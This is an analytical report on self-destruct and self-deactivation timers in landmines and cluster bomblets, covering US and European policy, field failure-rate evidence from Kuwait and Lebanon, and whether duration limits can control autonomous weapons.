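The United States divides landmines into "persistent" and "non-persistent" types, terms the protocol does not use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) defines persistent mines as those without self-destruction mechanisms and self-deactivation features, and it bars American forces from using them in operations. Because this definition depends on whether a mine has the mechanisms, a mine is still officially "non-persistent" after both have failed.

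The military case for these mines is that they let fewer troops slow a larger enemy, steer it into the defenders' fire and protect a unit's flanks. An army can do this for a few days and then move through the same ground itself. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*, a statement accompanying the 2020 policy, argues that giving up the ability to "deny terrain temporarily" would put American lives at risk, and that the timers prevent the mines from threatening civilians after a conflict. It puts the chance that an American mine is still active after a predetermined period at 6 in a million. That is about 170 times lower than the protocol allows, but the statement does not specify the period or describe the tests.

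Critics dispute both the reliability of the timers and their relevance. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls the "non-persistent" label artificial because some mechanisms will inevitably fail. It adds that the American mines are nearly 30 years old and that their failure rates are unpredictable and often unknown. Amnesty International USA considers self-destructing mines "equally indiscriminate" because the victim still sets them off. Even if the timer works perfectly, a child who steps on the mine on the second day is in the same danger as a soldier.

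Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argued in The Moscow Times (2024) that self-deactivation is "not enough" because deminers must approach every explosive object as if it might explode. Under the protocol's limits, a field of 10,000 mines that only just complies could still contain 1,000 intact mines after day 120, of which 10 would work. Deminers who cannot tell which 10 work have to treat all 1,000 as dangerous, and farmers have the same reason to stay off the land.

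Self-destruction can also hurt people when it works. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, images appeared to show American anti-tank mines in the southern suburbs of Shiraz. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that, according to the research group Bellingcat, three independent experts identified them as BLU-91/B mines, which aircraft scatter. Iranian state media reported several deaths and said some of the devices had exploded after people handled them. CBS could not verify the images, and U.S. Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that such mines can destroy themselves hours or days after landing, which endangers anyone nearby who does not know they are there. Because these are anti-vehicle mines, neither the Mine Ban Convention nor the 10% limit covers them.

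If each day that one mine stays live counts as one mine-day, ten thousand mines without timers produce 36.5 million mine-days in ten years, assuming nobody clears them and none decay. Ten thousand mines that only just meet the protocol produce at most about 425,000, or little more than 1% of that. This rough calculation assumes that the mines' timers fail no more often than the protocol allows. About 390,000 of the remaining mine-days fall in the first 120 days, when there may still be fighting nearby, so expiry helps families who come home after the war much more than those who have not yet been able to leave.

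### What the two bans decided

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines under all circumstances and makes no exception for mines that expire. During the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States sought an exception for Korea and changes that would have let it keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines in its mixed anti-tank systems. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

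The convention's preamble, as reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, condemns anti-personnel mines for killing and maiming civilians and for having severe consequences "for years after emplacement". A ban that exempted mines with working timers would address the long-term consequences, but those mines could still kill and maim civilians while live. A complete ban is also easier to apply, because an inspector who finds a stockpile of anti-personnel mines does not need to know how reliable the timers are.

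An exemption would also have favoured armies that could afford self-destructing mines. Landmine Monitor's *United States*, from the research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, gives figures for two American purchases. In 1990 the army paid $1.9 million for nearly 80,000 mines that could not self-destruct, or about $24 each. In 1997 the United States spent $120 million on about 463,000 self-destructing mines, or about $260 each. The comparison is loose because the newer mines were also built to be scattered by shell or aircraft. Still, a poorer state could fairly have objected to a rule that banned only the cheap mines.

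The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions gives some credit for expiry. A submunition is supposed to explode on or soon after impact, so self-destruction and self-deactivation serve mainly to deal with those that fail. Under Article 2, a weapon falls outside the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
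- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The additional conditions reflect the two ways cluster munitions harm civilians. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) explains that submunitions spread over a wide area without distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and that many fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. Self-destruction and self-deactivation address only the unexploded submunitions. The limit on numbers and the requirement to engage a single target are meant to reduce harm during the attack itself, which a timer cannot do.

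The Mine Ban Convention could not easily have copied this approach. Although a sensor might distinguish a tank from a field, an anti-personnel mine set off by a footstep has no comparable way to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

American presidents have disagreed about how far a timer makes a mine acceptable. In 2004 the Bush administration decided to stop using persistent mines of any kind after 2010. In 2014 the Obama administration restricted timed mines too. It banned the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines, confined their use to the Korean Peninsula and, as Just Security reported, promised to pursue solutions that would "ultimately" allow the United States to join the Mine Ban Convention.

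The first Trump administration reversed this in 2020 and allowed commanders to use non-persistent mines anywhere. President Biden restored the Korean limit in 2022. TRT World's *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines* reports that the stockpile then held an estimated three million mines, and that the United States planned to destroy any it did not need to defend South Korea. Yet in late 2024 his administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that it did so under a "limited exception" to its own transfer policy, and that Ukraine belongs to the convention that bans them.

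The current policy dates from 2 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden rules. His memorandum, published by the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, contains an interim policy with these main terms:

- American forces may not use persistent landmines in operations.
- Every activated landmine, scattered or hand-laid, must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and must have a back-up self-deactivation feature.
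- There are no general geographic limits.
- Senior regional and functional commanders, known as combatant commanders, may approve use in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances".
- The armed services must monitor the reliability of the timers in stored mines.

The interim policy goes beyond the CCW protocol in some respects. Its 30-day requirement covers anti-vehicle mines and hand-laid mines, even those inside a fenced area. But the policy sets no failure rate of its own, so there is still no figure for judging whether a batch of anti-vehicle mines fails too often.

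The 2025 policy closely follows the 2020 policy, with two differences. It omits the 2020 statement that some mines would have much shorter lives, such as two hours or 48 hours. It also limits dismantling to mines that are inoperable or unsafe, whereas the 2020 policy required the services to go on dismantling any persistent mines left in inactive stockpiles. A persistent mine in good condition could therefore remain in storage.

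Hegseth gave his officials 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. The interim rules stay in force until he signs a replacement, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. He wrote in his memorandum that he expects the permanent policy to include no geographic limits and authority for combatant commanders.

Human Rights Watch cites media reports that the United States is also buying new cluster munitions, in the form of 155-millimetre shells from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer, under a contract worth at least $210 million. The United States is not a party to the 2008 convention, so the convention's conditions on numbers, weight and targeting do not bind it.

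### The European withdrawals

Five European states have left the Mine Ban Convention since December 2025, the first countries to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that month, and Finland followed in January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*.

Their reason was Russia, which never joined the treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because military threats had "significantly increased". TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes Saulius Skvernelis, the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, as saying that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Lithuania had left the cluster munitions convention earlier that month. In Poland, the parliamentarian Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska argued that Ukraine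 had used almost three million anti-personnel mines at the start of the invasion and significantly delayed the Russians. That is a politician's estimate, and it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to anti-personnel mines rather than anti-tank mines, artillery or Russian mistakes.

Unlike the United States, the withdrawing states defend mines mainly as a deterrent on a threatened border. A mine that expires in 30 days suits that purpose badly because the army would have to keep replacing it. These states have promised to respect humanitarian law and protect civilians, but their public case doesn't depend on timers.

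The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), citing the *Landmine Monitor 2026*, reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that Polish production could start by the end of 2026. Estonia said in March 2025 that it had no plans to use anti-personnel mines.

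In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war. The other parties rejected this in December, because the convention has no suspension clause and a state at war cannot withdraw. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones deliver.

The convention still has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently. Campaigners cite the human cost as a reason to keep the ban. In the same report, Human Rights Watch counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% of them were civilians. The count combines casualties from anti-personnel mines, including improvised ones, with those from other explosive remnants of war. It does not separate mines with timers from those without, so it does not show whether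 timed mines are much safer.

Amended Protocol II is now the main treaty restriction on anti-personnel mines for the five states that left, since all of them remain parties to it. Which limits apply depends on how the mines are laid. Poland is looking for systems that lay mines by drone. Mines dropped this way would normally have to meet the 30-day and 120-day limits, because the protocol's definition of remotely delivered mines includes those dropped from an aircraft. If Poland scattered 15 million mines that only just complied, up to 1.5 million could remain after 30 days and up to 15,000 could still be live after 120. The protocol would not require the same mines to expire if soldiers laid them by hand behind a monitored fence.

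## How often timed mines and bomblets failed to expire

Armies and manufacturers base most of their claims about timers on range tests. Clearance teams have checked some of these claims in the field. In Kuwait, a contractor counted timed American mines left over from the 1991 Gulf War. In southern Lebanon, researchers counted unexploded Israeli bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms after the 2006 war. Both counts were far higher than the claims implied, but the Lebanese count is much better evidence of how often the weapons failed.

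### American mines in Kuwait

The Kuwaiti figures come from *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. The armed services told GAO that they had used 117,634 mines in the war, all of them scattered types with timers. Aircraft dropped more than 99% of these in a cluster bomb called Gator, which holds both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. Most American mines of this kind self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the setting. If a mine fails to self-destruct, its battery should run out within 120 days.

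The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and of self-deactivation at more than 99.999%. It based these figures on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, which it said had left no live mines behind. But according to the Army's own field manual, 2% to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended. At the Pentagon's rate, about 12 of the Gulf War mines should have failed to self-destruct, compared with between 2,400 and 5,900 at the manual's rate.

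After the war, the Kuwaiti government hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, an area of about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. The company employed more than 500 people, including about 150 retired American military bomb-disposal experts, and reported finding 1,977 American scattered mines. RAAM and ADAM in the table are artillery-fired mines.

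| Mine | Reported used in the whole war | Reported found in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

The RAAM line cannot be right, because the company reported finding more of these mines than American forces said they had fired. In a September 2002 letter to GAO, the Department of Defense cited this as evidence that the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. The department also complained that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded ordnance.

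GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no alternative data. It added that the Pentagon's project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and considered its methods and records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid the company by the area it cleared, so the company had no financial reason to inflate the number of mines. However, GAO did not examine the evidence behind the company's figures. It did interview seven former employees and officials, who stood by the figures.

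The services' figures were also uncertain because many records had been lost or destroyed. The Army could not say whether it had laid two minefields of an unknown type. Some Pentagon experts speculated that American forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported. Missing records or misidentified mines could explain the RAAM figures.

### What the Kuwaiti count can show

The company found 1,046 Gator mines in its sector, or 0.9% of all those the services reported dropping. If the Gator figures are roughly right, 0.9% is the minimum failure rate for the whole war, because it assumes that every Gator mine outside the sector expired on schedule. That minimum is about 90 times the Pentagon's failure rate. For the anti-personnel Gator mines alone, the minimum is about 3%. The failure rate within the sector is unknown because nobody knows how many mines landed there.

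Missing records cannot explain this discrepancy. At a failure rate of 0.01%, American aircraft would have had to drop more than ten million Gator mines to leave 1,046 behind, but the United States owned fewer than 700,000 in 1990.

A better defence of the Pentagon's figure is that many of the leftover mines may never have armed. In tests of the Gator system, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gator mines dropped in the war would have landed intact but failed to arm. All 1,046 that the company found could in principle have been among them, so the Pentagon's figure could still be correct for mines that did arm. The CCW protocol's failure rates also exclude unarmed mines, since they count only activated ones.

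The former employees did not accept this explanation. They told GAO that the mines had failed to self-destruct as designed and could have exploded if disturbed. Some thought they had seen Gator mines explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. The batteries should have been dead for months by then, so if the employees identified the mines correctly, these explosions would be cases of residual hazard.

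The company's figures, as GAO presents them, do not separate armed mines from unarmed ones, or dead batteries from working ones. They are good evidence that timed mines left a lot of explosive behind, but weaker evidence that the mines could still detect a victim. Casualty records add little, because the services could not identify the type of mine in 46 of the 81 American casualties they attributed to landmines. They attributed none of the 81 to American mines.

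In tests after the war, the failure rate depended heavily on the definition of failure. In one test of Volcano, another American scattering system, 66 of 564 mines failed, or about 12%. Only one mine, or 0.2% of the total, was a "hazardous dud", meaning an unexploded mine that could still go off. At least 24 of the failed mines had not armed, and others exploded too early or too late. An Army study in 2000 found higher dud rates for RAAM mines, at more than 7% for those with short timers and more than 10% for those with long timers.

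### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. Each should explode on impact, and if it does not, a slow-burning delay should destroy it a few seconds later. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% failed, and British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%.

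King, Dullum and Østern tested these claims in southern Lebanon for *M85* (2007). King is a former British army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern advised the demining charity Norwegian People's Aid. The Norwegian government paid for the work while states were negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions. *M85* argued against exempting bomblets from the ban just because they had self-destruct mechanisms. The three researchers therefore had a position to defend, but they published their site maps, counts and reasons for leaving out doubtful cases.

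To calculate a failure rate, the researchers needed to know how many bomblets Israel had fired at each site. The Israeli army had not released its strike data, so they worked the number out from the debris. Each shell leaves an empty casing, a crater where the casing lands, a base section and a metal plate that pushes the bomblets out. By matching these traces to the direction of fire and the pattern of explosions, the researchers could often tell how many shells had opened over a site. They then multiplied the number of shells by 49, the number of bomblets in each.

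A specially trained team searched the surface and used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, stopping 50 metres past the last find. It photographed each dud and recorded its position. The researchers also counted duds that the Lebanese army had already removed if they could establish where each had lain. If they could not work out the number of shells, they did not calculate a dud rate.

They confirmed 19 sites where Israel had used the M85 and studied six in detail. Three of the six had enough evidence for a firm figure:

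| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Altogether, 42 of 392 bomblets failed, or nearly 11%. The failure rate at the other three sites was uncertain, but the density of the duds suggested it was far above 1%. At one site, someone had filmed about 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. With a 1% failure rate, Israel would have had to fire about 40 shells at the same spot to leave that many, and the researchers found no sign of a strike that large.

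These rates cover only shells that opened properly. At Bafliyah, three more shells either opened too close to the ground or hit it unopened, and they left 43 duds among 147 bomblets. King and colleagues excluded these shells to measure the reliability of the bomblet rather than the shell. With them included, the site's failure rate would have been 25%. That figure is more relevant to a farmer at Bafliyah, who has to deal with all 49 duds.

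The evidence from Iraq is weaker because nobody kept systematic records. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there in 2003 recalled finding two to four M85 duds for each shell, which would mean a failure rate of 4% to 8%.

### Could the Lebanese figure be wrong?

The study's most obvious weakness is its choice of sites. Clearance organizations reported places where they had found duds, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded would never have entered the study. This bias raises the measured rate, but probably not by enough to explain the result. If each bomblet independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 61% of shells leave no duds. The remaining shells leave an average of 1.26 duds each, which gives an apparent failure rate of 2.6%, a quarter of the rate the study found.

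The researchers may also have missed some shells, in which case they underestimated the number of bomblets and overestimated the failure rate. But for 42 duds to be a 1% failure rate, about 86 shells would have had to open over the three sites, not the eight they counted. They could just as well have counted one shell too many at the first site, where some of the debris may have come from a shell that scattered its bomblets elsewhere. In that case, the failure rate there was about 13%.

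Other errors make the count too low. Detectors that search to 20 centimetres miss anything deeper. Soldiers and residents had removed some duds before the team arrived, and at one site a boy had reportedly thrown one onto the village rubbish dump. The Lebanese army said it had cleared three more duds from the first site, but the researchers left them out of the count because they could not verify the positions.

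The sample of eight shells is large enough to show that the M85 could fail about ten times as often as its supporters claimed, but too small to establish an average failure rate for the whole war, and the study does not give one.

Counts of remaining mines made months after laying miss those that self-destructed late. If a mine set to destroy itself after 4 hours explodes on the third day, it has been dangerous for much longer than its setting allowed, but a clearance team will find no mine to count.

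### Why weapons fail more often in the field

In 2006 Norway tested its own stock of M85 bomblets by firing 9,408 of them at flat, hard gravel, and 104 were duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. This result was mainly due to the impact fuze, which works well on hard ground, and the self-destruct mechanism contributed little. Almost all the bomblets exploded on impact, and most of the duds had never armed, so the mechanism had a chance to work in only 35 cases. It worked in 26 of them. Without it, there would have been 130 duds, a failure rate of 1.38%.

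On mud, snow or thick vegetation, more impact fuzes fail and more bomblets depend on the timer. A timer that fails one time in four then leaves many more duds than would be expected from the test. But such conditions cannot be the main explanation for the duds in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly hard and stony and the vegetation light. King and colleagues considered the conditions there favourable and expected worse results elsewhere.

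Damage before landing probably matters more. Bomblets can bend one another's fuzes as they leave the spinning shell, collide in the air or be hit by fragments from another that explodes early. More bomblets fail when the shell spins faster. In the Norwegian tests, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 1.47% when the gunners used a larger propellant charge. The researchers did not know which charge the Israeli gunners had used.

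The M85 bomblet's self-destruct delay starts only when the bomblet arms, and a damaged bomblet may not arm. The delay and the impact fuze also fire the same detonator, so if it is faulty, neither can set off the bomblet. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally had armed fully, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed. The rest had not armed fully, so neither mechanism could work.

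Storage and age also matter, because heat and damp degrade explosives and corrode metal, and burning delays tend to age faster than other parts. The M85 bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990, making them about 16 years old, while those in the Norwegian tests were eight or nine. The researchers doubted that age had much effect on well-kept ammunition. Tired or frightened crews also make mistakes, such as setting a shell to open at the wrong height, but the Lebanese figures leave out most failures of that kind. The study does not measure how much each cause contributed, so part of the gap between about 1% and about 10% remains unexplained.

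Scattered mines face some of the same problems. According to the Army manuals that GAO cites, the mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% come to rest on their edges, and some types do not arm unless they settle soon after landing. Their timers also have to last longer than the M85's delay, which burns for 15 seconds. A mine's electronics may have to keep working for 15 days in desert heat or under drifting sand.

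### Duds that supposedly pose no danger

Some of the lowest published dud rates exclude unarmed duds. The M85's manufacturer claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, counting only bomblets that had armed but not exploded. If half of the duds in Lebanon had armed, the comparable rate there was about 5%, roughly 80 times the manufacturer's figure.

Norwegian researchers tested whether unarmed duds were safe. They tumbled 133 duds from the 2006 firings, 93 of them M85s and the rest a similar German type, in cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 32 did, including 18 of the M85s. A failure rate that excludes unarmed duds therefore leaves out weapons that can kill someone who picks them up or carries them.

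Duds can also kill people who never see them. In April 2007, eight months after the fighting in Lebanon ended, a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden. Clearance teams had already removed at least 17 M85 duds from the surface of the strike area.

### Are timed weapons still better than untimed ones?

Even at the higher failure rates, defenders of timed weapons can argue that a timer saves lives. If an army scatters 10,000 mines without timers, nearly all may still be live when the fighting stops. With timers that fail 5% of the time, 500 remain, and the batteries in most of those should run down within four months. The army would have to scatter 20 times as many timed mines to leave the same number behind. For mines, this is a strong argument, and the Kuwaiti count does not refute it.

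The argument is weaker for bomblets, because a timer matters only for those that fail to explode on landing. In the Norwegian tests, the timer reduced the number of duds by only a fifth.

Self-destruct mechanisms may have made more difference in Lebanon. The mine action coordination centre there considered 25% a realistic failure rate for all the bomblets that Israel fired, most of which were older American types without such mechanisms. The M85, which had a self-destruct timer, failed less than half as often. King and colleagues warned that better design, newer stock, storage or manufacturing might explain the difference, rather than the timer. Israel also used a bomblet with the same body as the M85 but no self-destruct mechanism, which would have made a fairer comparison. The researchers confirmed 11 sites where it had landed but calculated failure rates only for the M85.

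Their figures do allow a rough estimate of how many duds the timer prevented. About 5% of the M85 bomblets had armed but then failed to self-destruct. If the mechanism worked three times out of four, as it did in Norway, it would have destroyed about another 14%, and the failure rate without it would have been about 24%. If it worked only half the time, it would have destroyed about 5%, and the failure rate without it would have been about 15%. Either way, the timer would have prevented a substantial share of the duds, but the remaining failure rate was still ten times what its supporters had promised.

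Israeli media reports suggested that Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left 40,000 duds. Confidence in the timers may also change how soldiers use the weapons. Human Rights Watch concluded that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. They fired 102,802 of these bomblets, mostly around Basra. At the 0.74% failure rate their commanders assumed, about 760 would have remained unexploded, but at the 4% to 8% implied by the Norwegian expert's recollection, roughly 4,000 to 8,000 would have.

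## What a time limit adds to control over an autonomous weapon

Even a timer that never fails cannot protect people the weapon hits before its time runs out. This limitation is acceptable under the landmine rules, which mainly protect civilians who come home after the fighting. An autonomous drone may fly for only an hour or two, so most of the danger comes during the attack itself, and a time limit needs a different justification. Supporters argue that time limits keep the weapon's actions within what its commander could foresee.

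The ICRC took this view in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which called for limits on duration, area and scale so that people could apply judgement and control to a specific attack. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues described three kinds of control: controls on the weapon, such as its targets, running time and area; controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and supervision by people who can step in. In their scheme, a time limit supplements the other controls.

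### From a forecast to a deadline

The argument for a duration limit has four steps:

1. Nobody approves the individual strikes of an autonomous weapon, so the commander has to judge before activating it whether they will be lawful.
2. That judgement depends on a forecast of who and what will be in the area, and of how the weapon will respond to them.
3. The forecast becomes less reliable as time passes.
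4. If the weapon stops while the forecast is still reliable, its strikes stay within what the commander judged.

The ICRC's December 2025 paper on humanitarian law treats activation as the beginning of the attack. The forecast made at that point has to cover the weapon's behaviour as well as the movements of civilians. Artificial intelligence may make that behaviour less predictable, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A time limit does little about this, because software that misreads a certain kind of vehicle will do so from the first minute.

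At the CCW experts' meeting in September 2026, Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. The statement comes from the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is not an official record.

Governments disagree about whether one judgement at activation is enough. Norway told the same meeting that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires commanders to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Israel held that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. Either view gives a reason for a time limit. A limit cannot replace the reassessment Norway calls for, but it reduces how much can change unnoticed. On Israel's view, a lawful attack may depend entirely on the forecast,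 so it matters even more that the weapon stops before the forecast is out of date.

Forecasts usually get worse with time, but not always. A commander may know that a market closes at dusk, which would make the area safer after that. A drone launched at 2 p.m. with a two-hour limit will still be searching when a nearby school lets out at 3:30. In such cases, fixed start and finish times protect civilians better than a time limit counted from launch. In a related proposal in September, the United States said that forces could adjust the timing or location of an attack as well as limit its length.

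A forecast stays reliable for less time in an area that changes quickly. Suppose reconnaissance finds no civilian vehicles in an area at launch, and vehicles then arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that none has arrived after *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). The table shows the longest flight for which that chance is at least 95%.

| Average gap between civilian vehicles | Longest flight |
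|---|---|
| 100 hours | About 5 hours |
| 10 hours | 31 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| 1 minute | 3 seconds |

The 95% figure is only an example, as the law sets no percentage. The weapon will not necessarily hit a vehicle that enters the area, and traffic also comes in bursts, as when families leave a town together because shelling has started. Still, the calculation shows how widely a sensible time limit can vary. On a road with one vehicle a minute, a forecast that the road will stay empty becomes unreliable within seconds, so no usable time limit can be based on it. The commander would need another safeguard, such as a sensor that reliably distinguishes lorries from missile launchers, or a person who watches the whole flight.

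### Fifteen minutes or two hours

A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide searches 25 square kilometres in fifteen minutes and 200 in two hours, if it never covers the same ground twice.

The area a drone could reach grows with the square of its flight time, so two hours puts 64 times as much ground within range as fifteen minutes. Without a set route or boundary, the commander has to forecast conditions across all of that ground, although the drone will scan less than 0.2% of it in two hours. If the commander confines the drone to 25 square kilometres, it scans the whole area eight times in two hours, and each pass may find people who were not there before.

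If a weapon makes mistakes at a constant rate, the expected number of wrongful attacks is that rate multiplied by the time it is active. Suppose the drone passes over 200 civilian lorries an hour and its software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a missile launcher, which makes 0.2 mistakes an hour. A drone that could strike repeatedly would make an average of 0.4 wrongful attacks in a two-hour flight and 0.05 in a fifteen-minute one.

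A loitering munition can strike only once, so finding a real launcher may end its flight before it makes a mistake. If it finds real launchers at an average rate of 0.8 an hour, these are the expected results:

| Result | 1,000 two-hour flights | 1,000 fifteen-minute flights |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a launcher | 692 | 177 |
| Hits a lorry | 173 | 44 |
| Hits nothing | 135 | 779 |

The shorter limit prevents about three-quarters of the mistakes, but also three-quarters of the useful strikes. With either limit, one strike in five hits a lorry. To hit 692 launchers on fifteen-minute flights, the force would have to launch about 3,900 drones, which would also hit 173 lorries, the same number as the longer flights did.

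A time limit reduces the number of strikes, but it makes each strike safer only if mistakes become more likely as the flight goes on. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that forecasts get worse.

Suppose instead that a patrol has just confirmed the area is free of civilian lorries, and that lorries then gradually return. The mistake rate starts at zero and rises by 0.2 mistakes per hour with each hour of flight. For a drone that can strike repeatedly, the expected number of mistakes after *t* hours is 0.1*t*². A two-hour flight again produces 0.4 expected mistakes, but a fifteen-minute flight produces about 0.006, or 64 times fewer. Eight fifteen-minute flights, each after a new patrol, produce 0.05, which is an eighth as many as one two-hour flight for the same time in the air.

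The benefit comes from the new patrol before each launch. If the crew launched eight drones in a row without rechecking the area, the lorries would keep returning and the total would be 0.4, as before. A duration limit is therefore most useful when it makes somebody recheck the area and decide whether to continue. A force that automatically replaces each expired drone could obey the limit but lose most of the limit's benefit.

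### Objections to duration limits

One objection to time limits is that time is a poor measure of danger, since ten minutes over a city can be worse for civilians than ten days in an empty stretch of sea. China's delegate used similar reasoning in September 2026, calling the draft's references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and arguing that different battlefields call for different measures. The delegate proposed keeping only the reference to types of targets. This is a good argument against a single time limit for every weapon, but a much weaker one against making commanders choose a limit for each attack, because a competent commander would choose a very short limit over a city or would not use the weapon there at all.

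Weapons can also do a great deal of harm in a short time, particularly if a force uses many at once. In the constant-rate example, one drone on a two-hour flight has about a 17% chance of hitting a lorry, while a thousand drones on fifteen-minute flights hit 44 lorries. A limit on each drone's flight time does not restrain the operation as a whole. Doing so requires a limit on the number of drones or attacks.

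The experts also disagreed about whether the text should refer to the number of engagements, a reference the chair had dropped from his September draft. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" covered the number of engagements but wanted the more concrete wording. It suggested that a weapon might need new authorization after a certain number of attacks. This would have the same advantage as a short flight, since a person would have to decide again.

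Another complaint is that any fixed limit is arbitrary, because a strike in the 61st minute is hardly worse than one in the 59th. The one-hour limit for drifting mines is open to the same complaint, but it has lasted more than a century, probably because it is simple and applies to one kind of weapon used in one kind of place. Autonomous weapons range from ship defences to small drones, and a limit that suited one would be far too long or too short for another.

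Commanders could instead set a limit for each mission and record the forecast behind it. Such a limit would fit the circumstances better, but outsiders would find it harder to enforce. Anyone can tell that a mine has been live for more than an hour, but a commander who sets a ten-hour limit can usually give some reason for it.

Duration limits also have a military disadvantage. A drone that hunts air-defence radars may have to wait for a crew to switch its radar on. If the crew learns that these drones expire after fifteen minutes, it can keep the radar off until they have gone. The attacker still benefits, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles, but keeping it off all day means launching one drone after another, which costs money and may expose the launch crews to attack.

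A longer time limit is easier to justify when the target is a radar than when it is a lorry, because a military radar is likely to remain a military target all day, while a lorry that carries ammunition in the morning may carry flour in the afternoon. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, partly because these are less likely to have become civilian objects by the time of the strike. Restricting the types of target can therefore justify a longer flight, although the commander still has to consider people who may come near the radar.

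A time limit adds less protection for air defence than for a drone that nobody can recall. Singapore's delegate pointed out that incoming threats may leave only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. But a crew can usually stay with an air-defence system and switch it off between attacks, for instance when an airliner approaches. A ship may also need to keep its defences ready for days, so a fifteen-minute limit would make them useless.

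A very short limit could make an attack more dangerous to bystanders. If a bus is passing the target, a drone with a minute left can't circle until the bus is gone, as it could with an hour left. The limit protects the passengers only if the designers make the drone abandon the attack when time runs out. If they make it strike the best available match before the deadline, the limit puts the passengers at greater risk.

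### How far the landmine analogy goes

Ukraine supported keeping the draft's measures of control, including limits on duration, and told the experts that these measures had parallels going back to the 1907 Hague conventions. In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment in the Yale Law Journal, John Lewis had argued that states should regulate such weapons rather than ban them, using the CCW's landmine protocol as a model.

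It is reasonable to compare mines with autonomous drones because both strike some time after the last human decision. The landmine protocol shows that armies with very different interests can accept a numerical time limit on a weapon they value.

The protocol's time limits on mines do not depend on a gun crew foreseeing who will cross the field before the mines self-destruct. A duration limit on a drone, by contrast, is meant to keep its strikes within what the commander predicted. The history of landmines offers almost no evidence that a time limit can do that.

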